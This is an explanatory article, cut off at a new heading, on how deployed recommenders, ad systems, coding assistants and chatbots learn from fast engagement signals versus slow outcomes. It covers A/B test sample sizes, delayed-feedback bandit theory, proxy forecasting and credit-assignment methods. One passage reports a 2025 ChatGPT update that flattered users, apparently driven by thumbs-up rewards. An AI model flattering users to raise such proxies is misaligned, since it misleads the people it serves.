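# Fast engagement signals and slow outcomes as rewards in deployed AI systems

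## What products observe, and when

Many AI systems keep learning from their users after release. A podcast app records which of its suggestions people play, and its developers use that record to improve the suggestions. Advertising systems, coding assistants and chatbots learn in a similar way. Some user reactions take much longer to observe than others. A click comes within about a second, a cancelled subscription comes months later, and a decision that someone regrets may never appear in the company's logs. Developers have to choose which of these reactions the system should learn from, and a system that learns only from the quick ones may get more clicks without improving later outcomes.

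Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries things, receives scores and adjusts. An *action* is a single choice by the system, such as showing a particular podcast or writing a particular reply. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its next action from the information it has. The *reward* is the number the system is trained to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them according to a set of reward signals, then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The reward must be a number that is available by the time training runs, but it need not be what the developer ultimately wants.

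A *fast signal* is a user reaction that the system observes within seconds or minutes of an action, such as a click, an accepted suggestion or a thumbs-up. A *slow outcome* is a result that appears days to months after the action, such as continued use, a purchase, working code or regret. The *delay* is the time between an action and the observation of its outcome. Plenty of useful information arrives between these two time ranges, as four familiar products show.

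| Time after the action | Podcast recommender | Online advertisement | Coding assistant | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a second | The user taps the suggested show or scrolls past | The user clicks or does not | The programmer accepts or rejects a suggested line | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a choice between two replies (often nearer a minute) |
| An hour | The user has played part of an episode | The quickest buyers have bought | The programmer has kept the edit, undone it or complained | The user has rephrased the question, carried on or left |
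| A day | The user returns to the show, or does not | Often more than half of the eventual purchases | The code has passed or failed tests and a colleague's review | The user comes back, or does not |
| Two months | Days and minutes spent on the show since first hearing it | Nearly all purchases, and some returned goods | How much of the code other people have since rewritten | Whether the user still visits or pays; whether the advice worked out, if anyone asks |

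*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a shelf of suggested podcast shows on Spotify's home screen. An "impression" occurs when a suggestion appears on the user's screen, and a "discovery" when the user plays part of an episode of a show that is new to them. The slow outcome is the number of days on which the user plays the show during the 60 days starting with the day of discovery, so a user who never returns after that day scores 1.

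A *conversion* is the purchase or sign-up an advertiser hopes for. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that over 58.7% of conversions in a 2020 dataset from the advertising company Criteo happened within a day of the click, and the rest came in over a long period. In *TWICE*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) count conversions in the video app Kwai's advertising system for 30 days after the click. Google counts them for up to 90 days, depending on the advertiser's settings, according to its page *Find out how long it takes for your customers to convert*.

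Coding assistants get the fastest first reactions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model in the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. For larger edits, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user reacts within an hour, and that the company can use these reactions to produce a new version of the model as often as every five hours. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a slightly later signal, the number of accepted characters that programmers keep, which is tracked along with the acceptance rate. But code stays in use for months or years. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release more than 400 versions before anyone learned how the first version's code had held up after 90 days.

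### Waiting, dividing and substituting

Delay causes three separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A system that learns from slow outcomes must keep acting while it waits for them. A podcast released today has no 60-day record. Zhang and colleagues explain that an earlier Spotify system learned only from completed records, so it gave new shows a fixed default estimate of how well they would hold listeners, whatever their content. A larger audience does not shorten the wait, because even a million people who discovered the show yesterday will not supply a completed record for two months. In advertising, the wait also makes the data stale. Li and colleagues point out that campaigns, traffic and users' intentions keep changing, so a model that waits 30 days for complete records learns from behavior that may no longer be typical. A model that doesn't wait, and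 treats every click without a purchase as a failure, mislabels everyone who buys later. People reading advertising reports can make the same mistake. Google warns advertisers that recent performance may look weak because the reports already include the money spent but not all of the resulting sales.

Theorists use *regret* to measure how much reward an algorithm loses while it learns, compared with always choosing the best action. Regret is smaller when an unfinished record already contains useful information about the final outcome. For example, a listener who returned on eight of the first ten days will probably have a high total by day 60. Zhang and colleagues call such partial, accumulating evidence *progressive feedback*.

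When the outcome arrives, the learner has to divide credit for it among the actions that came before. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone asks a chatbot ten questions a day for 60 days and then cancels. The company has 600 replies and one cancellation. Working out how much each reply contributed is called *credit assignment*. Some products use a fixed rule. Spotify's test credited an impression with 60 days of listening only if the user went straight from that suggestion to the show. If the user ignored the suggestion and later found the show by searching, the impression got no credit. This rule is simple but surely wrong for some listeners, such as those who saw the suggestion on Monday and searched for the show on Tuesday because of it. There are also general methods, such as discounting, which shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future.

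A long delay before an outcome doesn't necessarily make it harder to tell which action to credit. If a buyer saw a single advertisement and bought 20 days later, there is little doubt about which advertisement to credit. But if a coding agent makes 300 edits in an hour and the program then fails its tests, it is hard to tell which edits were responsible. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to move toward this second situation, working for hours between visits from the user. They predict that feedback will be rarer but "crisper", because the user will judge a finished result rather than one edit. Each judgment should then be more informative about the whole task, but it will also be spread over more actions.

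The remaining problem comes from trying to avoid these two. Instead of waiting for the slow outcome and dividing up the credit for it, developers commonly train on a *proxy*, an early measurement used in its place. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a Spotify podcast policy that optimized for the probability of immediate listening before the company extended it to longer-term goals. A proxy supplies plenty of data quickly, but it measures something slightly different from the slow outcome. How much the difference matters depends on how closely the proxy tracks that outcome, and on whether it still does after a system has trained hard to raise it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter its users, and a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably contributed to the flattery. A more elaborate proxy, the *surrogate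 index*, combines several early measurements to predict the slow outcome.

### Why slow outcomes are hard to see even after the wait

Companies find out whether a change helped by running an *A/B test*: they assign users at random to two versions of a product and compare the results. Chance alone will produce some difference between the groups, so the test needs enough users for a real effect to stand out. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard calculation. For an outcome that is either yes or no, the number of users needed in each group is roughly

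n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the share of users with the outcome and d is the difference that the test should be able to detect. The 16 reflects two conventions. The test should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of cases where nothing has changed, which contributes 1.96 to the formula, and it should catch a real effect of size d in 80% of cases, which contributes 0.84. The square of their sum is about 7.8, and comparing two groups doubles it.

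In a hypothetical example, a new ranking method raises the click rate from 10% to 10.5%. Then p is 0.10, d is 0.005, and each group needs about 58,000 users. The same change also raises 60-day *retention*, here the share of users who are still around after 60 days, from 60% to 60.1%. For retention, p is 0.60, d is 0.001, and each group needs about 3.8 million users. The two groups together need about 7.7 million users, which is most of the audience of a service with 10 million monthly users.

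Almost all of that gap comes from the effect d, which is five times smaller for retention than for clicks and is squared in the formula. The term p(1 − p) is less than three times as large for retention. The example therefore assumes that one change to a product moves retention much less than it moves clicks. This is usually reasonable, since whether somebody still uses an app after two months also depends on their job, their phone, rival apps and hundreds of other features. It is less reasonable for a narrower slow outcome, such as days spent on the show the system suggested.

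Purchases are also hard to measure because they are rare. In the industrial dataset of Li and colleagues, 0.64% of clicks led to a conversion within 30 days. By the same formula, detecting a 5% relative improvement in that rate takes about 990,000 clicks per group. In the invented click-rate example, 58,000 users were enough to detect the same relative improvement.

The formula somewhat overstates the advantage of fast signals because it assumes independent observations, and 50 sessions from one heavy user are not independent. In a small worked example by Zhou and colleagues, the simple rule requires 1,440 sessions, while a calculation that allows for repeated visits by the same people requires nearly 4,000. They also describe a real test at Apple that went from one week to four after this correction. A correction of that size reduces the advantage of clicks over retention but does not eliminate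 it.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms typically test a change for between three days and three months, and the participants agreed unanimously that the outcomes platforms care about most cannot feasibly be measured in that time. Large platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year, so they cannot run each one on millions of users for six months. A few changes get a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the old version for months so that the company can measure long-term effects. For the rest, companies extrapolate from the early results.

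### Continued use, task success and welfare

"Slow outcome" can refer to whether a user keeps returning to a product, succeeds at what they were trying to do with it, or is better off for having used it. These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Someone who settles a dispute with a landlord after one conversation with a chatbot and never opens it again counts as a loss in the retention figures. Someone else may return every night and get good answers to every question, but sleep badly as a result.

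In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes people come back to useful things, and it argues that real help will lead them to subscribe. This argument is plausible for many uses, but it is a company's account of its own aims, and it assumes a link between help and return visits that a careful study would have to test.

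Continued use is by far the easiest of the three to measure, because the product logs it automatically. Measuring task success usually requires evidence from outside the product, which can mislead. For example, how long code survives before programmers modify it is a slow outcome that anyone can count, but it is only a rough guide to whether the code worked. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects and found that programmers did not modify code from AI agents sooner than code from humans. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that within 14 days of acceptance into a project, programmers had modified 8.3% of the lines from human-supervised assistants, 12.0% of those from the agent Devin and 9.6% of those written by humans. However, the human figure for the whole study period rises from 30.1% to 50.3% if the count includes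 outside code that people had copied into their projects. A modified line has not necessarily failed, either, since only 35.6% of the later changes to agent code were corrections, compared with 32.5% for human code.

Purchases are hard to place in this scheme. A conversion is a success for the advertiser, but it is one for the buyer only if they wanted the product and still want it a month later. Returns suggest regret, and Google lets advertisers adjust their conversion figures for them, but many people keep purchases they regret.

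Product data contain the least information about users' welfare. Click logs don't record a user's debts, loneliness or health, so researchers have to ask people, preferably the same people more than once, and compare them with others who used the product differently or not at all. Such studies are slow and expensive, while companies collect figures on continued use every day as a by-product of running the service. If listeners in a test spend more days with a podcast over two months, researchers have measured continued use, but they would still have to ask the listeners whether they were glad they spent the time.

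## What waiting costs a learner, in theory

Theorists usually study delay through the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, which were once called one-armed bandits. A gambler faces K machines, each with an unknown average payout, and can pull one lever per round for T rounds. The gambler can learn what a machine pays only by playing it, so some pulls will go to poor machines. In a recommender, the machines are shows, a round is one recommendation, and the payout is whatever reward the developers have chosen.

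Regret has an exact definition here. If the best option has an average reward of μ* and option i has an average of μᵢ, then each choice of i loses Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ on average, and

regret = sum over all options of Δᵢ × (number of times the learner chose i).

When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and arrive immediately, good algorithms keep regret to roughly √(KT) for K options and T rounds. With 10 options and a million rounds, that is about 3,200, or 0.003 per decision. Late rewards are not discounted, so a delay increases regret only because the learner keeps making poor choices while it waits.

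### Random and adversarial rewards

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that how much delay harms learning depends heavily on how the rewards are generated. Suppose first that each option's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. They run an ordinary bandit algorithm, built for instant rewards, inside a program that keeps a queue of results for each option. When the inner algorithm selects option 3, the program checks queue 3. If a result is waiting, the program passes it to the inner algorithm, which then makes its next selection. If the queue is empty, the program keeps choosing option 3 for real users until a result for option 3 arrives.

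The inner algorithm never experiences a delay. It may get results in a different order from the one in which users produced them, but this is harmless, because one random draw from option 3 is as informative as another. The only waste is the extra times the program chose option 3 while its queue was empty. At any such moment the inner algorithm has already used every result that has arrived, so the extra choices cannot outnumber the results still outstanding. Each one costs Δ₃. Adding up over the options gives

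regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum of Δᵢ × Gᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the largest number of outcomes for option i that are outstanding at any one time (on average, if the delays are random). If there is a maximum delay, the added term stops growing however long the learner runs.

In the other case, which theorists call *adversarial*, the rewards may follow any sequence at all. Nobody has to be hostile. The guarantee simply has to hold even if tastes shift at the worst possible moment. The queue no longer works, because a result from a thousand rounds ago may be useless now. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of the base algorithm. A copy that has made a choice stays busy until its outcome arrives, and a free copy makes the next choice. If at most G outcomes are outstanding at once, G + 1 copies are enough, and each handles about T/(G + 1) rounds. If a single copy has regret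 c√T without delay, the total is

(G + 1) × c√(T/(G + 1)) = √(G + 1) × c√T.

Delay therefore multiplies the regret. The copies don't share what they learn, so each has to find the good options for itself.

Joulani and colleagues had not ruled out a better bandit algorithm, and later work found one. For a fixed delay of D rounds, *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) puts the best achievable regret at about √((K + D)T), up to logarithms. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, achieved the optimum for varying delays, which is √(KT) plus a term that grows with the square root of the total delay. So delay adds a term to the regret in both cases. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, describe the distinction more accurately. The added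 term keeps growing with T when rewards are adversarial, but not when they are random.

An example shows why regret has to grow with the delay. If rewards change once every 1,000 rounds and results arrive 1,000 rounds late, the learner must make every choice in a block before it sees any result from that block. A million rounds then amount to only 1,000 separate decisions, each counting 1,000 times as much, so regret is on the order of 1,000 × √1,000, or about 32,000.

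| 10 options, a million rounds, delay of 1,000 rounds | Regret, leaving out constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| No delay | 3,200 |
| Delay, random rewards | 4,200 |
| Delay, adversarial rewards, best algorithm | 32,000 |
| Delay, adversarial rewards, separate copies | 100,000 |

Real options also resemble one another, so a learner can infer something about other comedies from a result for one comedy podcast. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, study options described by n features, with random rewards. An earlier bound for this problem added n^(3/2) times the average delay, or 1,000 times the delay for 100 features. They remove that factor, provided that the time an outcome takes is unrelated to how good it is. If the two are linked, the factor is √n, or 10 for 100 features, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better.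 Such links are common in commerce. The paper's example is a large transaction, which takes longer to verify than a click takes to register, so the earliest results are not a fair sample.

### The cost at the scale of a large service

The term that delay adds stops growing, so it matters little over a long enough run. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) calls the loss from delay with random rewards "negligible". But the bounds express delay in rounds, and a large service gets through rounds very quickly. A service that makes 10 million recommendations a day and judges them by a 60-day outcome will make 600 million decisions before the first complete reward arrives.

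If the same options stayed on offer for ten years, the service would make 36.5 billion decisions, and the 600 million made before the first record is finished would be under 2% of them. But if a podcast finds most of its audience in the first two months, those 600 million are nearly all the decisions that matter. Suppose (the figure is invented) that a show chosen blindly brings half a day less listening than the best show. The service then loses 300 million listening days before it has one finished record. Doubling the traffic doubles the loss, because twice as many outcomes are outstanding. This is why Zhang and colleagues want low regret before any reward is complete, and why their bound for Spotify's algorithm depends on the quality of the progressive feedback.

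### Forecasting through a proxy

*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) describes an online bookshop that wants to recommend ebooks its customers will finish within 90 days. A system that waits for this outcome learns nothing about a new book for three months. But after one day, the shop knows how far each buyer has read and can use this as a proxy.

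In their problem, the system forecasts outcomes rather than choosing. Each round, an item comes up and the system gives a probability for each possible outcome. The system learns the outcome D rounds later, and there are N distinct items. Its penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, and regret is how much its penalty exceeds that of the best possible forecaster.

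A *direct forecaster* keeps a separate estimate for every book. In the worst case, books arrive one after another, and the system makes a burst of D forecasts about each one before its first outcome returns. With N books, regret therefore scales with D × N.

The *factored forecaster* keeps two tables instead. One records, for each book, how often buyers reach each proxy value, such as "read less than a third". The other records, for each proxy value, how often buyers go on to finish. The forecast combines them:

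P(finish | book) = sum over proxy values z of P(z | book) × P(finish | z).

The first table needs only the early signal, which the theory treats as immediate, so the system can start filling in a new book's row straight away. The second table has to wait for the outcomes, but it has only a few rows and all the books share them. The delay adds to the system's regret while it learns those few rows, but not again for each new book, so regret scales with D + N. With a delay of 10,000 rounds, 1,000 books, three proxy values and two outcomes, the bounds of Mann and colleagues, without constants and logarithms, are 20 million for the direct forecaster and 63,000 for the factored one.

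The advantage arises because items come up in bursts. If they came up at random from a fixed catalogue, the direct forecaster's regret would also scale with D + N. Mann and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a shop with new products every day is closer to the worst case.

The method also relies on the strong assumption that, once the proxy is known, knowing the item doesn't help predict the outcome. For example, someone who has read a third of a thriller after a day must be exactly as likely to finish it as someone who has read a third of a tax manual. This assumption will often be false. Developers can include some of the missing information, such as the book's length, in the proxy, though this adds rows to the table that can only be filled in once outcomes arrive. Mann and colleagues also built a second version that learns a correction for each item from the late outcomes.

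They tested both versions on data from a popular marketplace. The outcome was what users had done with an item seven days after acquiring it, and the proxy was the same measure after two days. When new items kept appearing, both versions beat the direct forecaster. When the items came from a stable set of 100, the direct forecaster beat the plain factored version because the assumption did not hold in the data. The corrected version did about as well as the direct forecaster. In another test, the systems predicted whether a GitHub project would receive at least three changes in three weeks, with the first week's activity as the proxy. When the researchers switched from quiet projects to busy ones, the factored versions recovered about two and a half weeks sooner.

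### Options that change before their outcomes arrive

*Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) extends this idea to bandits whose options change in appeal. If an abrupt change comes every D rounds, where D is the delay, each result is obsolete by the time it arrives, and a learner that relies on final outcomes cannot learn at all. This would happen with a shelf of shows that is replaced every month but judged by 60 days of listening. If changes are rarer, such a learner still has to choose without current results for D rounds after each one.

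One algorithm uses only recent rounds to estimate how often each option produces each early signal, and the whole history to estimate what each signal is worth. The delay adds to its losses only once. In simulations with 8,000 rounds and three changes, algorithms that ignored the signals kept losing at a steady rate when delays were long, even one that was given the time of each change.

All of this depends on the link between an early signal and the final outcome staying the same. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the link can change arbitrarily, the best guarantee is still about √((K + D)T), the same as with no early signals. If the link is random but fixed, and there are S possible signals, D becomes the smaller of S and D. In the table's example, three possible signals would cut the adversarial figure from 32,000 to about 3,600, plus a one-off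 term of roughly 1,700. A thousand signals would not help, because the learner has to learn separately how each one relates to the outcome.

These are worst-case results, and a signal whose meaning drifts can still be useful. In the GitHub test, the proxy helped even though the link between early and later activity differed between quiet and busy projects. But a wrong model can do lasting damage. Vernade and colleagues ran a simpler test, without delay, in which the reward was unrelated to the signal in some rounds. When this happened in 10% of rounds, their algorithm did about as well as a standard one that ignored the signals. At 30%, it failed whenever the unrelated rewards changed which option was best, while the standard algorithm still learned.

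### Totals without labels

In the models so far, the learner knows which action produced each late reward. Pike-Burke and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round, as a shop might see its total daily sales without knowing which advertisement led to which sale.

Their solution is to play one option for a long unbroken stretch. Some of the previous option's rewards arrive during the stretch, and some of the current option's rewards arrive after it ends, but on average each group contains only about as many rewards as there are rounds in the mean delay. If the mean delay is 50 rounds and the stretch lasts 5,000, these misplaced rewards distort the option's estimated average by at most about 0.01. The algorithm drops options that are clearly worse than the leader, then repeats the process with finer comparisons. It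 needs to know the mean delay or an upper limit on it. With that information, its regret is of the same order as with labelled rewards, apart from a logarithm, although in simulations it did worse by a constant factor.

The result is surprising, but hard to use when outcomes are very slow. With a mean delay of 60 days and a steady flow of users, a company would have to show everyone the same option for stretches of 600 days to keep the spill to a tenth of the total, and few would do that.

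### Users who change

The main limit of these models is that they assume an action leaves the user unchanged. In the model of Vernade and colleagues, the learner returns to the same starting point after every choice. Zhang and colleagues treat each day's users as a new group and assume that a person's listening depends only on the one recommendation they received. They contrast this approach with methods that model how a recommendation today affects the same user's later engagement.

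Real users remember earlier recommendations. Someone who tries ten disappointing shows in a month may stop trusting the recommendations, and the eleventh will then do badly even if it is good. A bandit algorithm would lower its estimate of the eleventh show as a result. Adversarial models allow rewards to fall over time, but they don't solve this problem, because regret compares the learner with a fixed choice over the same sequence of rounds. If the learner's own choices drove listeners away, the fixed choice is scored on the same reduced audience, and the learner's regret can still be low.

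## How one outcome can be divided among many actions

The bandit models described so far assume that an action doesn't affect the conditions for the next one. Theorists use a *Markov decision process* when it can, as when a user's trust can build up or wear out. The *state* describes the situation when the system acts. After each action, the system receives a reward and moves to a new state. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each new state, depending on the old state and the action.

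Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, model an endless product feed as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the user's profile plus every item shown so far, with the user's reaction to each and the time spent on it. The action is the next item in the feed. The next state is uncertain because the user may click, buy, scroll on or leave. The reward is a weighted sum of clicks, scrolling and a term that is larger the sooner the user comes back, so it mixes fast signals with a slower one.

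The *return* from any point adds up the rewards still to come, starting with the next one, r₀:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The *value* V(s) of a state s is the average return from that state if the system keeps following its current policy. Q(s, a) is the average return if the system first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The action's *advantage* over what the policy would usually do is Q(s, a) − V(s).

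Knowing the advantage of every action would be enough to improve a system, but the available data contain only sequences of actions followed by outcomes. Working out how much each action contributed to an outcome is called the credit assignment problem, which the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) points out that when feedback is late and noisy, a good decision is hard to tell from a lucky one.

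### Whole returns and next predictions

The most direct method, *Monte Carlo* learning, waits for the full return and moves the prediction for each visited state part of the way toward it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1. *Temporal-difference* learning doesn't wait. As soon as the system reaches the next state, s′, it uses the prediction for that state in place of the rest of the return:

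V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, written δ. It is positive when the last step went better than expected.

In an invented example, a language app gives each user five lessons, and each user then subscribes, which earns a reward of 1. The predictions made before each lesson all start at 0, there is no discounting, and α is 0.5. After the first user, Monte Carlo learning moves all five predictions halfway to 1. Temporal-difference learning changes only the last one, because at each earlier lesson there was no reward and the next prediction was still 0. After the second user, the prediction made before lesson 4 rises to 0.25, and each additional user extends the change back by one lesson.

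*Eligibility traces* are a compromise. Each state has a trace e(s), which records how recently the system visited it. At every step the learner multiplies all traces by γλ, where λ is between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the trace of the current state. It then updates every state at once:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

With λ at 0, this is the one-step method. With λ at 1, it is close to using full returns. The table uses 0.8.

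| Predicted return before lesson | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, after 1 user | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Temporal difference, after 1 user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Traces, after 1 user | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Monte Carlo, after 5 users | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Temporal difference, after 5 users | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
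| Traces, after 5 users | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

In this chain, temporal-difference learning needs nine users before its first prediction reaches one half. With 50 lessons, it would need 99. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) derives a steeper increase, in which the number of updates needed to correct a wrong prediction grows exponentially with the number of delay steps.

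The example makes Monte Carlo learning look better than it is because nothing in it happens by chance. Suppose instead that the app has two opening lessons, both leading to the same second lesson, and that 10% of users subscribe. If 100 people got opening A and 900 got opening B, a Monte Carlo estimate for A uses 100 outcomes and has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A temporal-difference estimate uses the prediction for the shared second lesson, which is based on all 1,000 people, so its standard error is about 1 point. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) show that this pooling of trajectories fully determines how much temporal-difference learning reduces error in the long run, and that the reduction can be "enormous or nonexistent". In *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, Pan and Schölkopf (2026)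 find that, with enough data, the variance of temporal-difference learning is no higher than that of Monte Carlo learning. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) gives theoretical support for using the method on rare outcomes, which include most purchases.

Temporal-difference learning can also use progressive feedback when outcomes take 60 days. Mann and colleagues' factored forecaster works the same way with one intermediate step.

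Both methods of saving time need a state that contains everything relevant about the past. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) presents a small task in which the first choice determines the final reward but the states in between look identical. A temporal-difference learner that updates from one of those states can't learn which first choice was better, because the prediction there averages over both. Monte Carlo learning can, though random rewards along the way slow it down. Real logs often lack relevant information too, since two users with the same clicks may feel very differently about the product. Zou and colleagues also warn that when a neural network updates its predictions from its own later predictions, using data that an older policy collected, the predictions can diverge instead of settling.

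### The discount factor as a choice of timescale

A learner with discount factor γ gives little weight to rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away, a distance called its *effective horizon*. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. If each step is one recommendation and a user gets 50 a day, that is two days. A reward 60 days away is 3,000 steps ahead, so its weight is 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. It would have to be about 12 trillion times as large as the reward for an immediate click to count as much.

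The same 0.99 applied once a day would give the 60-day reward a weight of 0.55, so a discount factor means little without knowing the length of a step. Discounting per recommendation also gives different users different horizons. 100 steps take about five hours for someone who sees 500 recommendations a day, and 20 days for someone who sees five. The system would therefore give delayed outcomes the least weight for its heaviest users, probably without anyone having intended it.

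Developers would need a discount factor of about 0.99967 to get a horizon of 60 days at 50 recommendations a day. Each return would then include many more chance events. If the noise in each reward is independent, the standard deviation of the return is about five and a half times what it is at 0.99. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) describes discounting as a biased stand-in for the total reward, which developers accept partly because it makes learning easier. A low discount factor in a deployed system therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its developers think next month is unimportant.

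Romoff and colleagues try to avoid the choice by learning several horizons at once. Suppose V₁ is the value with a short horizon and V₂ the value with a long one. The system learns V₁ in the usual way and separately learns the difference, W = V₂ − V₁, which satisfies

W(s) = average of [(γ₂ − γ₁)V₁(s′) + γ₂W(s′)].

The immediate reward cancels out of the long-range part, which in effect becomes a separate learning problem with the short-range prediction as the source of its reward. The short-range part can learn quickly, and the developer can give each part its own step size. Romoff and colleagues double the horizon from one part to the next, so 13 parts would cover horizons from one recommendation to 4,096.

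On a ring of five states, with horizons from 4 to 250 steps, the method did as well as a single value function or better. The researchers then tried it on nine difficult Atari games, with a longest horizon of 100 steps. One version scored clearly higher than the standard algorithm in four games, including Hero, where it averaged about 29,000 points against 21,000. It scored much lower in Zaxxon and also lower in Wizard of Wor. Those two games give a reward roughly once every 100 steps, while Hero gives about 13 in the same span. Errors in the short-range predictions carry over into the long-range ones, and a longer minimum horizon brought the scores back to the standard algorithm's level. This is discouraging for subscriptions and purchases, which look much closer to the rare rewards in Zaxxon than to the frequent ones in Hero. *Composite Q-learning* (2019) extended the idea to learning from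 data collected by another policy.

### Moving the reward to the steps that mattered

RUDDER keeps the total reward the same but changes when the learner receives it. A neural network with memory learns from completed sequences of states and actions to predict the final return at every step. The learner then receives each change in the prediction as an immediate reward.

Invented predictions for the same five lessons show how this works. The network predicts a return of 0.2 before the first lesson, then 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 after each lesson in turn, and the user then subscribes. Each lesson's reward is the change in the prediction, so the rewards are 0, 0.4, 0, −0.1 and 0.4. Adding the starting 0.2 and a final correction of 0.1 brings the total to 1, the same as before. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy doesn't change, even when the network predicts badly, because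 every sequence keeps its original total. If the network predicts perfectly, the expected future reward is zero, so the learner can judge an action by its average immediate reward.

The first tests of RUDDER used three artificial tasks. In one, an agent on a grid can run away from a bomb, earning a small reward at every step, or approach and try to defuse it, incurring a small penalty at every step but with a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end. The immediate rewards favor running away, which is the worse choice, and RUDDER learned to ignore them sooner than the other methods at every delay tested. RUDDER's advantage over temporal-difference learning grew exponentially with the delay.

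RUDDER's results on Atari games were more modest. It learned faster than a standard algorithm in 32 of 52 games and finished with a higher score in 29. Its gains were large in Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, which the researchers picked out for their delayed rewards, though each average came from only three training runs. The researchers warn that the network has difficulty with very long sequences and can create misleading rewards.

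Later methods simplified the prediction step. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several. One fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the observed return. Another spreads the return evenly across the steps, and a third fits the total from a random sample of steps, which takes less computation.

The service still has to wait for the first outcomes, because the network trains on completed sequences. Once trained, the network could score a new listener's first week immediately, but the service would then be relying on a proxy for the outcome.

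### Judging actions in hindsight

Eligibility traces give more credit to recent actions, whether or not they had anything to do with the result. Harutyunyan and colleagues call time a heuristic and propose to learn relevance from the data instead. Their method looks back from an outcome and calculates how much more common an action was before that outcome than it is in general:

hindsight ratio = P(action | state, outcome) / P(action | state)

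Suppose a service recommends a documentary to 20% of users in a certain state, and 4% of all users in that state later subscribe. Among the subscribers, 30% had been shown the documentary. The ratio of the two shares is 30/20, or 1.5. By Bayes' rule, users who were shown the documentary subscribe at 1.5 times the average rate for that state, or 6%. If 20% of subscribers had been shown it, the ratio would be 1 and the documentary would get no credit.

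The general formula multiplies every later reward by the ratio for the state in which it arrived:

Q(s, a) = immediate reward + average of the sum of γᵏ × ratio × rₖ over later steps k.

For advantages, the multiplier is the ratio minus 1, so rewards unrelated to the action drop out. A single sequence can also improve the estimates for every action the system could have taken, because the average includes everyone who passed through the state, whichever action the system took.

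Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on three small problems: the task with identical middle states, a chain with a shortcut that the policy rarely takes, and a choice between two actions with overlapping random rewards. It beat standard algorithms on all three, although each of its two versions failed to help on a problem that hid the information that version needed. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied the method to Atari games and improved performance on some of them. On many others, the network that estimates the ratio learned too slowly or was unstable. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also focuses on the difficulty of estimating the ratio. This difficulty is likely to be severe in a large catalogue, where the policy may choose a given item once in 100,000 times and a tiny error in either probability changes the ratio a great deal. *Hindsight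 Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents.

### Predicting an outcome and causing it

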